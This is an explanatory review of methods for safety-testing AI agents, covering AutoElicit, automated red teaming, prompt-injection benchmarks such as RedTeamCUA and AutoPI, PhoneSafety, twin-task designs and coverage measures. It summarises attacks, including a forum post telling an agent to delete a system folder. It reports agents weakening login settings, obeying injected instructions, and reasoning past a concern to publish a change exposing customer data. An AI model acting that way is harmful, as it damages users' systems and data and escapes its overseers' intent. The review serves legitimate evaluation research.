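Fixed tasks take a lot of work to write. The 300 tasks in OS-Blind took more than 1,000 hours. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work with AutoElicit, a system that looks for small changes to harmless instructions that lead an agent to do damage nobody asked for. (This is not the Jones who led the forecasting study.) In one example, a user wants an account with limited access to a computer, and the agent weakens the login settings for every account.

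In its first stage, AutoElicit prepares starting points, or seeds:

1. It records what is on the screen at the start of an OSWorld task and how an agent normally carries the task out.
2. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur along the way and rewords the instruction slightly to make it more likely.
3. Three other models score the proposal. They check, among other things, that the harm is possible in this environment and that the instruction still sounds like an ordinary request with a safe interpretation.
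4. The first model revises its proposals, and the system keeps those that a majority of the judges rate highly enough.

This stage produced 361 seeds from 66 tasks for a few hundred dollars.

The second stage runs the agent. One model summarises what the agent did, and an evaluator decides whether it caused harm. If the agent caused no harm, a model rewrites the instruction based on the failed attempt, and the new wording must pass the same checks before the agent sees it. AutoElicit allows up to ten rounds per seed and stops once the evaluator finds harm.

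| Agent | Seeds in operating-system tasks | Harm found | Seeds in tasks with several apps | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 109 | 72.5% | 194 | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 136 | 81.6% | 171 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 85.0% | 60 | 86.7% |

All three are earlier models. Jones and colleagues also tried some of the most dangerous seeds on the later Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been replaced too. According to their automatic evaluator, 80% of the operating-system seeds and 70% of the others led to harm.

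The 72.5% for Haiku is the share of seeds for which at least one attempt succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often Haiku causes harm in ordinary use. The 109 seeds came from only 14 tasks. About one seed in ten led to harm that the evaluator rated high or critical.

Some of the successes were false alarms. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the harms that the evaluator had reported and confirmed 79.5% of them. If that rate applies to Haiku's operating-system seeds, the 72.5% falls to about 58%. The researchers confirmed a smaller share in a follow-up with Claude Opus 4.5 and 30 especially dangerous seeds, where the evaluator reported harm for 28 seeds and they confirmed 17.

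Repetition may explain another part of the result, because some of the harms AutoElicit found might have appeared if Jones and colleagues had run the original tasks more often. For Haiku and Operator, they kept only tasks that caused no harm in five runs with the original instruction. Five clean runs are weak evidence that a task is safe, since they are compatible with a harm rate of up to 45% by the method used for Saban's results. A task that causes harm in 10% of runs would pass this filter 59% of the time, and ten more runs with the same wording would then have a 65% chance of producing harm at least once.

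The search also has limits that more rounds would not remove. It varies the instruction but leaves the apps and files as OSWorld supplies them. The first stage favours harms that seem plausible from a normal run, so it covers unusual paths less. The results also depend partly on the agent used in the search. Jones and colleagues took 117 rewordings that had worked on one of the Claude models and tried each one three times on seven other agents. Between 35% and 54% caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. A search run on one of those agents from the start might have found different rewordings.

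### When a search keeps finding the same failure

Jones and colleagues grouped Haiku's 437 successful rewordings by what had gone wrong and found 29 broad clusters. Counting only the successes would hide this repetition, which is a particular problem when designers reward a search only for succeeding.

Tava (November 2026) measured the effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. One language model learned to write attacks and another learned to resist them, both from the results of earlier attacks. The attacking model wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request. Training made it more likely to produce attacks like those that had worked, but did not reward it for finding a second way to succeed.

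Tava converted the attacks into lists of numbers with a program that places similar texts close together, then compared their spread before and after training:

diversity retained = average distance between attacks after training ÷ average distance before training

In one run the average distance fell 40%, from 0.228 to 0.137. At the final check, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Over the same period, the first attack went from working on at most 4% of requests to working on between 58% and 85%. One family of attacks grew from 14% of the successes early in training to 63% at the end.

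The size of the loss is uncertain because the attacks had grown longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length gives ratios of about 0.7. Tava also chose when to stop after seeing intermediate results. The two models were small and exchanged only text, so the study provides no direct evidence about agents that operate computers. But developers have seen the same problem in larger systems. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker settled on a narrow class of strategies when the company trained it against a single defender. Google now rewards its own attacker for finding new techniques, not just new wordings.

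If an attacker devotes nearly all its attempts to one kind of failure, it will stop finding other kinds, and the curve of distinct failures will flatten, which can make the search look finished. The attacker could have reached those other kinds, unlike a GUI tester stopped by a login screen, but its training steered it away from them.

### Counting variety beside success

Two recent systems report the variety of their attacks as well as their success. Both test agents that act by calling tools, such as an email service, rather than by operating a screen. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes each test by its harmful consequence, the general method of attack and the place where the agent encounters the attacker's text. It counts each combination that works once, however often it works. AutoPI, built by Damianakis and Psounis, uses a published classification of 34 techniques and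 counts a technique as covered if at least one attack that uses it succeeds.

| Search | Success rate | Variety among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE, pursuing known leads only | 45.5% of tests | 24 combinations |
| ASPIRE, looking for new leads only | 40.0% of tests | 81 combinations |
| ASPIRE, doing both | 52.4% of tests | 96 combinations |
| Climbing the Hill, a rival that trains its attacker | 84.1% of scenarios | 21 of 34 techniques |
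| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% of scenarios | 31 of 34 techniques |
| AutoPI, refining one starting attack | 68.2% of scenarios | 20 of 34 techniques |

In both papers, a search with a higher success rate can find much less variety. When ASPIRE only pursued known leads, its success rate was 5.5 points higher than when it only looked for new ones, but it found fewer than a third as many combinations. Defences can also rank differently by success rate than by variety. Of three defences tested against ASPIRE, PI-Guard reduced the success rate the most, while MELON eliminated the most combinations.

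Because a larger set of successes tends to include more techniques, Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI's full search covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. Using equal samples narrowed AutoPI's lead over PIMiner. AutoPI also has an advantage because it works through the same classification that the researchers use to score it. When they included every scenario, PIMiner did as well as AutoPI or better on a measure of text similarity that ignores the classification.

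Unlike coverage in app testing, AutoPI's coverage counts a technique only when an attack using it succeeds. A low figure may therefore mean that the search was narrow or that the agent was hard to break. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded with only 9 of the 34 techniques, even though it tries all of them in any scenario it fails to break. Reporting which techniques were tried, as well as which worked, would separate the two explanations.

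The denominators also differ. AutoPI's 31 of 34 is a share of a published list, but ASPIRE gives no total for its 96 combinations, although He and colleagues also report reaching 98.4% of the agents' tools. Neither system varies the screens an agent meets, so either can score well for variety of attacks while testing only a small set of situations.

### What developers report about computer use

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use a benchmark called IPI Arena, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Its public release contains 41 scenarios, with 18 on tool use, 15 on coding and 8 on computer use. The developers may have more that are not public.

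Each public scenario begins with a conversation that the designers have already filled in, and a language model simulates the responses of any tools the agent calls. The agent doesn't have to navigate through a series of screens to reach the hazard, so the result shows how it responds to a prepared situation, but not how often it would get there by itself. There are also only eight computer-use scenarios. If an agent resisted the attacks in all eight, and they were a random sample of similar scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to 31% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence.

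Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed collection of attacks from a public competition and test with attackers that adapt to the model. Anthropic warns in a system card, quoted in the AutoPI paper, that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker's success rate means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the attacker had for each scenario.

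Even a large number of attempts can leave a known weakness mostly unexplored. In tool-use tests that Google reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker free to choose its methods had 150 attempts at each scenario, and the model resisted it in 60% of scenarios. When Google limited the attacker to one technique, that figure fell to 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, but it evidently devoted too many of its attempts to others.

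## When an agent fails before it can do harm

A computer-use agent can get through a safety test without doing harm because it never found the dangerous page or couldn't work the controls on it. Many evaluations count such a run as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone agent that is asked to download a song and reaches a page demanding a paid subscription. The agent can stop and ask the user, tap "subscribe" and spend the user's money, or tap an empty part of the screen. Neither asking nor tapping an empty area spends the user's money, but only asking is evidence of good judgement.

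### Three conditions for harm

The subscription page is what Tang and colleagues call a safety-critical moment, a state in which the agent's next action can decide whether the run stays safe. To do harm there, an agent has to reach the page, take an action that bears on the decision, and pick the unsafe one:

P(unsafe) = P(arrives) × P(relevant action, given arrival) × P(unsafe, given a relevant action)

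Each factor has a measure:

- The arrival rate is the share of runs in which the agent gets to the safety-critical moment.
- The capability-failure rate is the share of those moments at which the agent takes neither the safe nor the unsafe action. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of a relevant action.
- The conditional unsafe rate is the number of unsafe actions divided by all safe and unsafe actions.

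A low product can come from any of the three. These invented agents all cause harm in 5.4% of runs:

| Agent | Arrives | Takes a relevant action | Picks the unsafe action | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs if it arrived and acted 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets lost | 10% | 90% | 60% | 5.4% | 48.6% |
| Can't work the controls | 90% | 10% | 60% | 5.4% | 48.6% |
| Usually chooses safely | 90% | 60% | 10% | 5.4% | 8.1% |

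The last column matters to a developer who is about to release a more capable version. Only the third agent would remain fairly safe.

### What phone agents do at the risky moment

Tang and colleagues built PhoneSafety to measure what agents do once they reach a safety-critical moment. People carried out planned tasks on real Android phones, which produced 4,512 recordings in more than 130 Chinese apps. The team found 736 usable safety-critical moments in these recordings and kept 700. In 221 of them the agent should ask the user to confirm something, and in 195 it should refuse a harmful instruction. The rest test whether the agent does more than the user authorised (170), falls for a deceptive button (78) or grants a permission the app doesn't need (36).

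The model receives the user's instruction, the recent actions, the screen and a rule about when to ask for permission. It then proposes one action, which a program compares with a safe and an unsafe reference action. A tap matches if it lands within about 14% of the screen's dimensions from the target. An action that matches neither reference counts as a capability failure.

Two people who work with mobile apps also independently labelled a sample of the outputs. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 for the representative outputs and 0.75 for the borderline ones. The categories are therefore reasonably clear to people, but these figures don't measure how well either person agreed with the program that scored the models.

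The main results cover the 684 moments that the program could score:

| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Conditional unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 68.6% |
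| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 39.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 62.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 79.8% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |

AutoGLM took the second-fewest unsafe actions of the eight agents, slightly fewer than Gemini. But it took the safe action at only 19.0% of the moments, compared with 62.0% for Gemini. When the two agents took a relevant action, AutoGLM chose the unsafe one more than twice as often as Gemini did.

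### If AutoGLM could act as often as Gemini

Gemini took a relevant action at 72.4% of the moments. If AutoGLM did the same and kept its conditional unsafe rate, its unsafe rate would be

72.4% × 33.3% ≈ 24%

This is an illustration and not a forecast, because a change that makes a model more capable may also change what it chooses.

The result also depends on where the extra actions would occur. Based on the percentages for each type of moment, 64 of AutoGLM's 65 unsafe actions were responses to harmful instructions. At the other 492 moments, it acted safely 99 times and unsafely once, and did neither 392 times. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. When the safe response to a harmful instruction is to end the task, any readable action that continues the task counts as unsafe, even a tap that would miss its button. An agent's mistakes therefore hide less unsafe behavior in these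 cases than elsewhere.

If AutoGLM instead matched Gemini's rate of relevant action within each type of moment but kept its own conditional unsafe rate for that type, its overall unsafe rate would be about 17%. This assumes no unsafe actions on deceptive screens, where AutoGLM has no conditional rate because it never took a relevant action. If every relevant action there were unsafe, the overall rate would be about 25%.

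On a subset of 102 moments where the safe and unsafe actions are taps on well-separated parts of the screen, AutoGLM had an unsafe rate of zero, the lowest of the eight models. It never matched the safe target either, so its harmlessness looks least like caution here. Poor aim alone probably can't explain the misses, because the two matching areas can cover up to 12% of the screen and random taps would have hit one of them now and then. Perhaps AutoGLM seldom tapped at all, or gave coordinates in a form that the program misread. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that formatting problems contribute to the capability-failure rate.

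### Does the capability-failure rate measure capability?

If capability failures reflect inability, weaker models should have more of them. Tang and colleagues found that success on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with the share of relevant actions (r = 0.906), but much more weakly with the share of those actions that were safe (r = 0.239). They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

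With eight models, a single model can determine such a result. Without AutoGLM, the published figures give correlations of 0.79 and 0.71, so among the other seven, the more able models did tend to choose more safely. Still, ability doesn't guarantee safe choices. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 have nearly the same score on ordinary tasks (though Claude's score allows a looser tolerance for taps), but their conditional unsafe rates are 12.0% and 68.6%.

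In a more direct test, the team ran five models on 200 of the moments, with and without the screenshot. Without it, the average capability-failure rate rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. An evaluator who counted only unsafe actions would conclude that removing the screenshot had made the agents three times safer, but their judgement hardly changed. The conditional unsafe rate, which is the average unsafe rate divided by the average rate of relevant action, was 20% with the screenshot and 18% without it.

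However, the capability-failure rate depends on the prompt as well as on ability. When the team changed the prompt so that agents could act directly if the user's request gave them enough authority, Gemini's rate rose from 30.0% to 46.5% and Claude's from 38.0% to 51.5%, even though the models were no less able than before.

### Starting at the injected text

PhoneSafety can't measure whether an agent would reach the moments it tests, because it places the model there. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried both placing the agent at the point of attack and having it get there itself. They connected OSWorld's virtual desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and planted an attacker's instructions on them. In one task, the user wants to install a small software package with the help of a forum post, but the post contains an instruction to delete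 a system folder first. The benchmark combines 9 ordinary goals with 24 attack goals and has four versions of each pair, for a total of 864 tests.

In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the attack. Liao and colleagues therefore wrote scripts that do the navigation, so that in most of their tests the agent starts on that page, much like direct launch in app testing. For 50 tasks they also let agents start from the beginning:

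| Agent | Attack success, starting at the injected text | Attack success, starting from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 94% | 42% |
| Operator, with its built-in checks | 46% | 10% |

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference largely to limits in the agents' capabilities, such as failures to navigate. They also inspected every full run by hand, and their counts make it possible to separate the steps. An attack of this kind usually takes several actions, so inability can also show up after the agent has decided to comply. The factors below therefore come in a different order from PhoneSafety's:

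| Agent, starting from the beginning | Reached the attack | Tried to obey it, given arrival | Completed it, given an attempt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, no checks | 39 of 50 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 23 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
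| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

(The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose published outcomes add up to only 47 of 50. Ten of those runs stopped suddenly for no stated reason.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both have an attack success rate of 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost before reaching the attack in 15 runs and failed to complete it in 7, but it tried to obey nearly every attack it reached. Opus 4.6 reached the attack in every run and completed it whenever it tried. It avoided harm in the other 25 runs because it recognised the attack and said so. A developer who saw only the success rates would not know that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needs better judgement in almost every case, while Opus 4.6 already shows it half the time.

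Better navigation without better judgement can make an agent more vulnerable, as happened with Opus 4.5. It reached the attack in 96% of runs and tried to obey it in 89% of those, and attacks succeeded against it more often than against any other model tested. These models are no longer current, and the 50 tasks are ones on which attacks had worked especially well, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

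### What a prepared start changes

If starting at the injected text reproduced the situation that agents reach by themselves, multiplying the arrival rate by the success rate from the prepared start would give the success rate of full runs. It doesn't:

| Agent | Arrival rate × success from the prepared start | Success observed in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% × 100% = 70% | 50% |
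| Operator, no checks | 78% × 94% = 73% | 42% |
| Operator, with checks | 92% × 46% = 42% | 10% |

So navigation failures explain only part of the drop, and very little of it for Operator with its checks, because it got lost in just 4 of 50 runs.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. From the prepared start, an attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs, whereas the full runs have one outcome per task. On the whole benchmark, the published breakdown implies that attacks succeeded in about 32% of individual runs against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 3% against Operator with its checks. The any-of-three rule raises these rates to 42.9% and 7.6%. Task selection probably also inflates the prepared-start figures, since the team picked the 50 tasks for their high success rates in that setting.

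The two kinds of run also had different step limits: 10 from the prepared start and 50 from the beginning. Liao and colleagues reworded the tasks for the prepared start too, because some agents wasted steps by leaving the correct page and navigating back to it. In the full version of the software task, the user asks the agent to look for a relevant post in a forum. In the prepared version, the user says that the instructions are "on this post". An agent could reasonably take that as the user vouching for the page.

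A prepared start also leaves out the history that an agent builds up on the way, including its plan, its mistakes and what it has already read. It also puts the risky decision at the beginning of the run. Ding and colleagues found that safety training takes effect mainly in an agent's first few steps and rarely re-engages later, so a prepared start might make an agent look more cautious than it would be forty steps into a job. In the *RedTeamCUA* comparison, attacks succeeded more often from the prepared start, so if this effect was present, the other differences outweighed it.

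PhoneSafety keeps some of the history by giving the model a record of recent actions. Without that record, the average capability-failure rate rose from 35.3% to 40.6%. But the record describes what a person did on the phone, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier choices.

An evaluator can learn more by combining full runs with scripted starts than by using either alone. Full runs show how often the agent reaches a point where it could do harm, and which states it gets itself into. Each time the agent reaches such a point, the evaluator could save the state of the machine and the agent's history, then restart from there many times to measure what the agent chooses. Scripted starts are the only way to test moments the agent never reaches by itself. Results from those moments suggest what harm the next, more capable version might do, but they don't estimate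 current risk.

### Pairing each hazard with a harmless task

Another way to tell caution from inability is to check whether the agent can do the work when nothing is wrong. *Beyond Task Completion*, from September 2026, pairs each hazard with a verified capability task. One language model writes an ordinary task, such as entering a pay formula in a timesheet and displaying the result to two decimal places. Other models prepare the files, write a program to check the work, and produce examples of correct and nearly correct work. The pipeline keeps the task only if the program gives no credit to the untouched file, full credit to the correct work, and less than full credit to every nearly correct example.

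The pipeline then adds one hazard: a fake dialog, planted text on the screen, an imitation website, stray login details or a note with malicious instructions. The goal and the checker stay the same, and a safe way to finish remains. A detector looks for the forbidden event after every step, because an agent could trigger the hazard and then restore everything before the end. The score is

score = task completion × (1 if the agent never triggered the hazard, otherwise 0)

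An agent that gives up or gets lost earns little or nothing, even though it has done no harm.

The design serves mainly to produce training data, and its verification covers the task and the checker, so an evaluator would still have to run each agent on both versions to learn whether it can do the work. The paper's safety results come from OS-Blind, where, as the paper acknowledges, an agent can avoid harm through safe completion, refusal or "incidental task failure". In the main result, training raised the share of OS-Blind tasks without harm from 5.0% to 66.3%. When the team left out just 81 examples of refusals, the share was only 13.0%, so much of the improvement may consist of agents declining the work.

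*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which work mostly through files and commands, on 212 risky tasks. Each task has a harmless twin that requires the same kind of work. For example, if the risky version asks the agent to merge code while a required check is failing, the check passes in the twin. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts.

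This rule makes a large difference for weak models. Qwen3.5-4B, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed the twins of 51.9% of the 212 tasks and caused harm at least once in 95.5% of those tasks. If it caused no harm in the 102 tasks it couldn't do, then without the rule it would look safe on about 107. Ability can't explain the difference between Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Both completed 97.2% of the twins, but their rates of harm were 24.3% and 63.6%.

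*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that browse the web. It counts a failed attack as a defence only if the agent can carry out the same interaction without the attack. The paper argues that counting every failed attack overestimates security, especially for weaker agents.

Twins have limitations too. An agent may fail one because it refuses harmless work, and Feng and colleagues can't distinguish this from inability. Each agent also faces a different set of tasks, about 110 for Qwen3.5-4B and 195 for Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark deliberately places risky material on the path to finishing the task, so its results provide little evidence of how often agents would encounter such material in ordinary work.

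Completing the twin doesn't prove that an agent could complete the harmful act, either. On the forum and file-sharing site in *RedTeamCUA*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to leak private files in about half of the relevant tests and never succeeded, although it could do the ordinary tasks. *RedTeamCUA* therefore reports attempts, as judged by a language model, separately from successes.

### More reasoning and more harm

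If an agent never hesitates, anything that makes it more capable should make it more harmful. Sun and Zhang (2026) provide some evidence from robot control in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated robot arm, which it operates by writing code, and 36 tasks that could cause harm. Some are innocent requests with a hidden danger, such as wiping an object with a cloth when the cloth is wet and the object is electronic. In others, the user asks for something offensive, or an attacker hides instructions in an email or a software update.

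| Reasoning effort | Innocent request, unsafe result | Malicious request carried out | Hidden instructions followed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 72.2% |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 75.0% |
| High | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 94.3% |

(The published percentages imply these counts, with one malicious request missing at high effort.)

The agent never refused or asked for confirmation at any level of reasoning effort. Sun and Zhang classify all the remaining runs as failed attempts, in which the agent tried to do the task and couldn't. On that reading, the conditional unsafe rate was 100% throughout, and extra reasoning only made the agent better at finishing the task. The differences between categories fit this explanation, since success rose on tasks that involved handling objects or drawing but not on those with hidden instructions,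 some of which count as harm as soon as the agent changes a setting and saves it. However, success on hidden-instruction tasks had almost no room to rise.

Other explanations are possible. The counts suggest one run per task at each level, and low and medium effort differ by a single task. The labels also have no category for an agent that avoids the danger without mentioning it, for example by picking up a dry cloth, so a few of the "failed attempts" at low effort may have been sensible choices. More reasoning might also increase an agent's persistence more than its skill, leading it to keep retrying when it would otherwise have stopped.

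Longer reasoning might also help an agent argue itself out of its doubts. Feng and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K3 noticed that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out a pause, and published the change. But GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse anything at low effort either, so this effect can explain little of the rise in the robot tests.

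More capable agents don't have to be more harmful. In *V³AST-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Opus 4.8, both running in Claude Code, each completed 92.0% of the harmless twins. Opus 4.6 caused harm in 52.8% of eligible tasks, while Opus 4.8 did so in 20.9%.

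## Coverage measures proposed for the behaviour of agents

Counts of tasks, hazards or attack techniques describe how broad a test is, but it is harder to measure how much of an agent's behaviour the test exercised. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reviewed the testing of agents and found no widely accepted standard of adequacy, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. Developers use their own judgement on each project. Some test the edge cases they can think of, some group similar user requests and sample from the groups, and some set a failure rate they will accept.

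Ordinary code coverage is little help in testing agents, because a language model makes most of an agent's choices and has no lines or branches that correspond to them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a shift in recent research from trying to cover every possible action to looking for evidence that test runs exercised the agent's declared workflow, tool rules and restrictions under realistic conditions. Testers can then calculate coverage as a share of the declared items, but the score depends on what the list of items omits.

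### Five scores in AgentAssay

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures for agents that work by calling tools, such as a product search or an order system:

| Dimension | Score | What 100% would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called at least once ÷ tools available | Every other way of using each tool |
| Paths | Different sequences of actions and tools ÷ estimated number of possible sequences | What the agent passed to each tool, and sequences the tests could never produce |
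| States | 1 − e^(−distinct states seen ÷ λ) | The score approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ extreme values listed | Ordinary values, and combinations of extremes |
| Models | Language models tested ÷ models the agent should support | How often each model fails |

Tool coverage and path coverage would be of little use for testing a computer-use agent. If its only tools are click, type and scroll, it will probably use all three in its first task and reach 100% tool coverage. A path records which tool the agent used at each step but not what it clicked or typed, so a click on "Cancel" and a click on "Delete" count as the same step.

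The number of possible paths is usually unknown, so Bhardwaj estimates it with Chao1, a formula ecologists use to account for unseen species. If every path in the record appears at least twice, the estimated total equals the number found and the score is 100%, which a team could achieve by repeating three easy tasks.

In the formula for states, λ is the number of distinct states a tester expects from this kind of agent. An agent that shows exactly λ states scores 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. One that shows 50 states scores 39% if λ is 100 and 92% if λ is 20. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this is circular, because a tester has to run the agent to find a sensible λ. The tester also has to decide which states to treat as the same, as app testers do with screens.

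AgentAssay combines the five scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fifth root. If four dimensions score 0.9 and one scores 0.1,

overall coverage = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.58

An ordinary average would be 0.74. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean because it penalizes imbalance, and a zero in any dimension makes the overall score zero. But five scores of 0.58 would also give 0.58, so the overall score doesn't show whether there is one large gap or several moderate ones. How much a gap matters also depends on the reader. A developer who tests one of ten supported models scores 0.1 for models, but this hardly matters to a customer who uses only the tested model.

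### Behaviour within and between agents in FLARE

Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, test systems in which several agents share a job. In one example, a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director produce a short video. FLARE has a language model read the system's source code and write two lists:

- For behaviour within agents, it lists each agent's tasks. It adds three malfunctions: producing no valid output for three turns, continuing to loop after the work is done, and drifting away from the assigned role.
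- For behaviour between agents, it lists every permitted order in which they can take turns.

Coverage is the share of each list that appears in the logs, with a language model matching the two. If the video agents must work in a fixed order, the second list has one entry, which a single normal run covers. If they can organise themselves, the list has two entries, because the voice actor and the designer can swap places.

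On 16 small open source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the behaviour between agents, compared with 87.4% for the best of three other tools. Scores for behaviour within agents were closer, at 91.4% for FLARE and 90.1% for LLM-Fuzzer, which varies the user's requests. Hui and colleagues attribute this to the applications, whose agents mostly have one simple task each, so almost any run completes the list. Without the malfunctions, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both scored 100%, and even PythonFuzz, which scrambles its input byte by byte, scored 94.0%.

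If the denominator includes malfunctions, a well-behaved system can't reach 100% coverage, because its agents would have to go wrong in every listed way.

Even 100% coverage would leave most user requests untested. FLARE varies the model settings and the order of turns but keeps to a small, fixed set of requests, because new ones would need new rules for judging the result. Coverage is also a poor measure of the quality of the work. In one failure FLARE found, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan, though it had still performed the task of analysing listings.

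The score also depends on which model writes the lists and matches the logs. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% between agents and from 91.4% to 81.6% within agents, but the number of non-crash failures found rose from 56 to 67.

### Instructions in a reusable skill

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) uses the instructions in skill files, such as one for editing spreadsheets, as the denominator of its coverage measure. A language model extracts the instructions, people correct the list, and each entry takes the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that". One entry requires an agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

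An instruction counts as covered once its condition arises in a run. A separate label records whether the agent followed it. If the agent calculates the values in Python and pastes them in, the instruction is covered but not followed. If the task involves no calculated values, the instruction is not covered. Separating the two labels avoids the ambiguity in AutoPI's count of attack techniques.

Tan and colleagues applied the measure to SkillsBench (a different benchmark from the SkillBench that Saban used), which has 87 tasks with 202 skills attached. The tasks involve 5,298 instructions if each instruction is counted once for every task that uses its skill.

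| Model and agent software | Instructions covered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 43.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 38.7% | 52.9% |

The least successful configuration covered slightly more instructions than the most successful one. Small differences in coverage may mean little, though, because a language model judged whether each instruction was covered. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with people 88.6% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98.1%. The finding that more than half the instructions were not exercised is more reliable, and it reflects the tasks more than the agents. A task that only requires extracting text from a PDF gives an agent no reason to use the rest of a PDF skill.

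A score of 100% would mean that every condition arose at least once. The measure would still leave out situations that the skill's author never considered, and one success wouldn't show that an agent follows an instruction reliably. The measure also counts obedience as correct. If a malicious skill file contained an instruction to upload private files, as in Saban's tests, an agent that complied would pass.

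### Tests of the code around the model

An agent also contains ordinary code, called the harness, that sends requests to the model, carries out the model's actions and keeps track of the results. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers had tested this code in ten popular open source agents. Most of these agents write software or do research, but one, Browser Use, operates a web browser.

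The researchers focused mainly on code that depends on the model's output. Their analysis tool finds each place where the program calls a language model, then follows the returned values through the rest of the code. Any line or branch that uses such a value, or that runs only because of one, counts as dependent. For example, if the model asks for a tool called "search", the line that looks up that name is dependent, while the line that opened the connection to the model is not. On average, developers' tests ran 44.27% of the dependent lines and 41.18% of the dependent branches. For Browser Use, the figures were 28.30% and 25.48%.

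Xiong and colleagues drew a random sample of 700 decision points from the dependent code and sorted them by purpose. A decision point is fully covered if the tests exercise every outcome, such as both "yes" and "no".

| What the decision controls | Decisions sampled | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tool actions | 165 | 63 (38.18%) |
| Handling of results from earlier actions | 87 | 16 (18.39%) |
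| Recovery from errors | 51 | 9 (17.65%) |
| Orchestration, such as which step or agent comes next | 98 | 14 (14.29%) |
| All decisions, including two other types | 700 | 179 (25.57%) |

The tests never reached about half of the 700 decisions, including 62 of the 98 that control orchestration. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool actions are easier to test because they follow a fixed format. A developer often has to recreate the history of a long run to test an orchestration decision.

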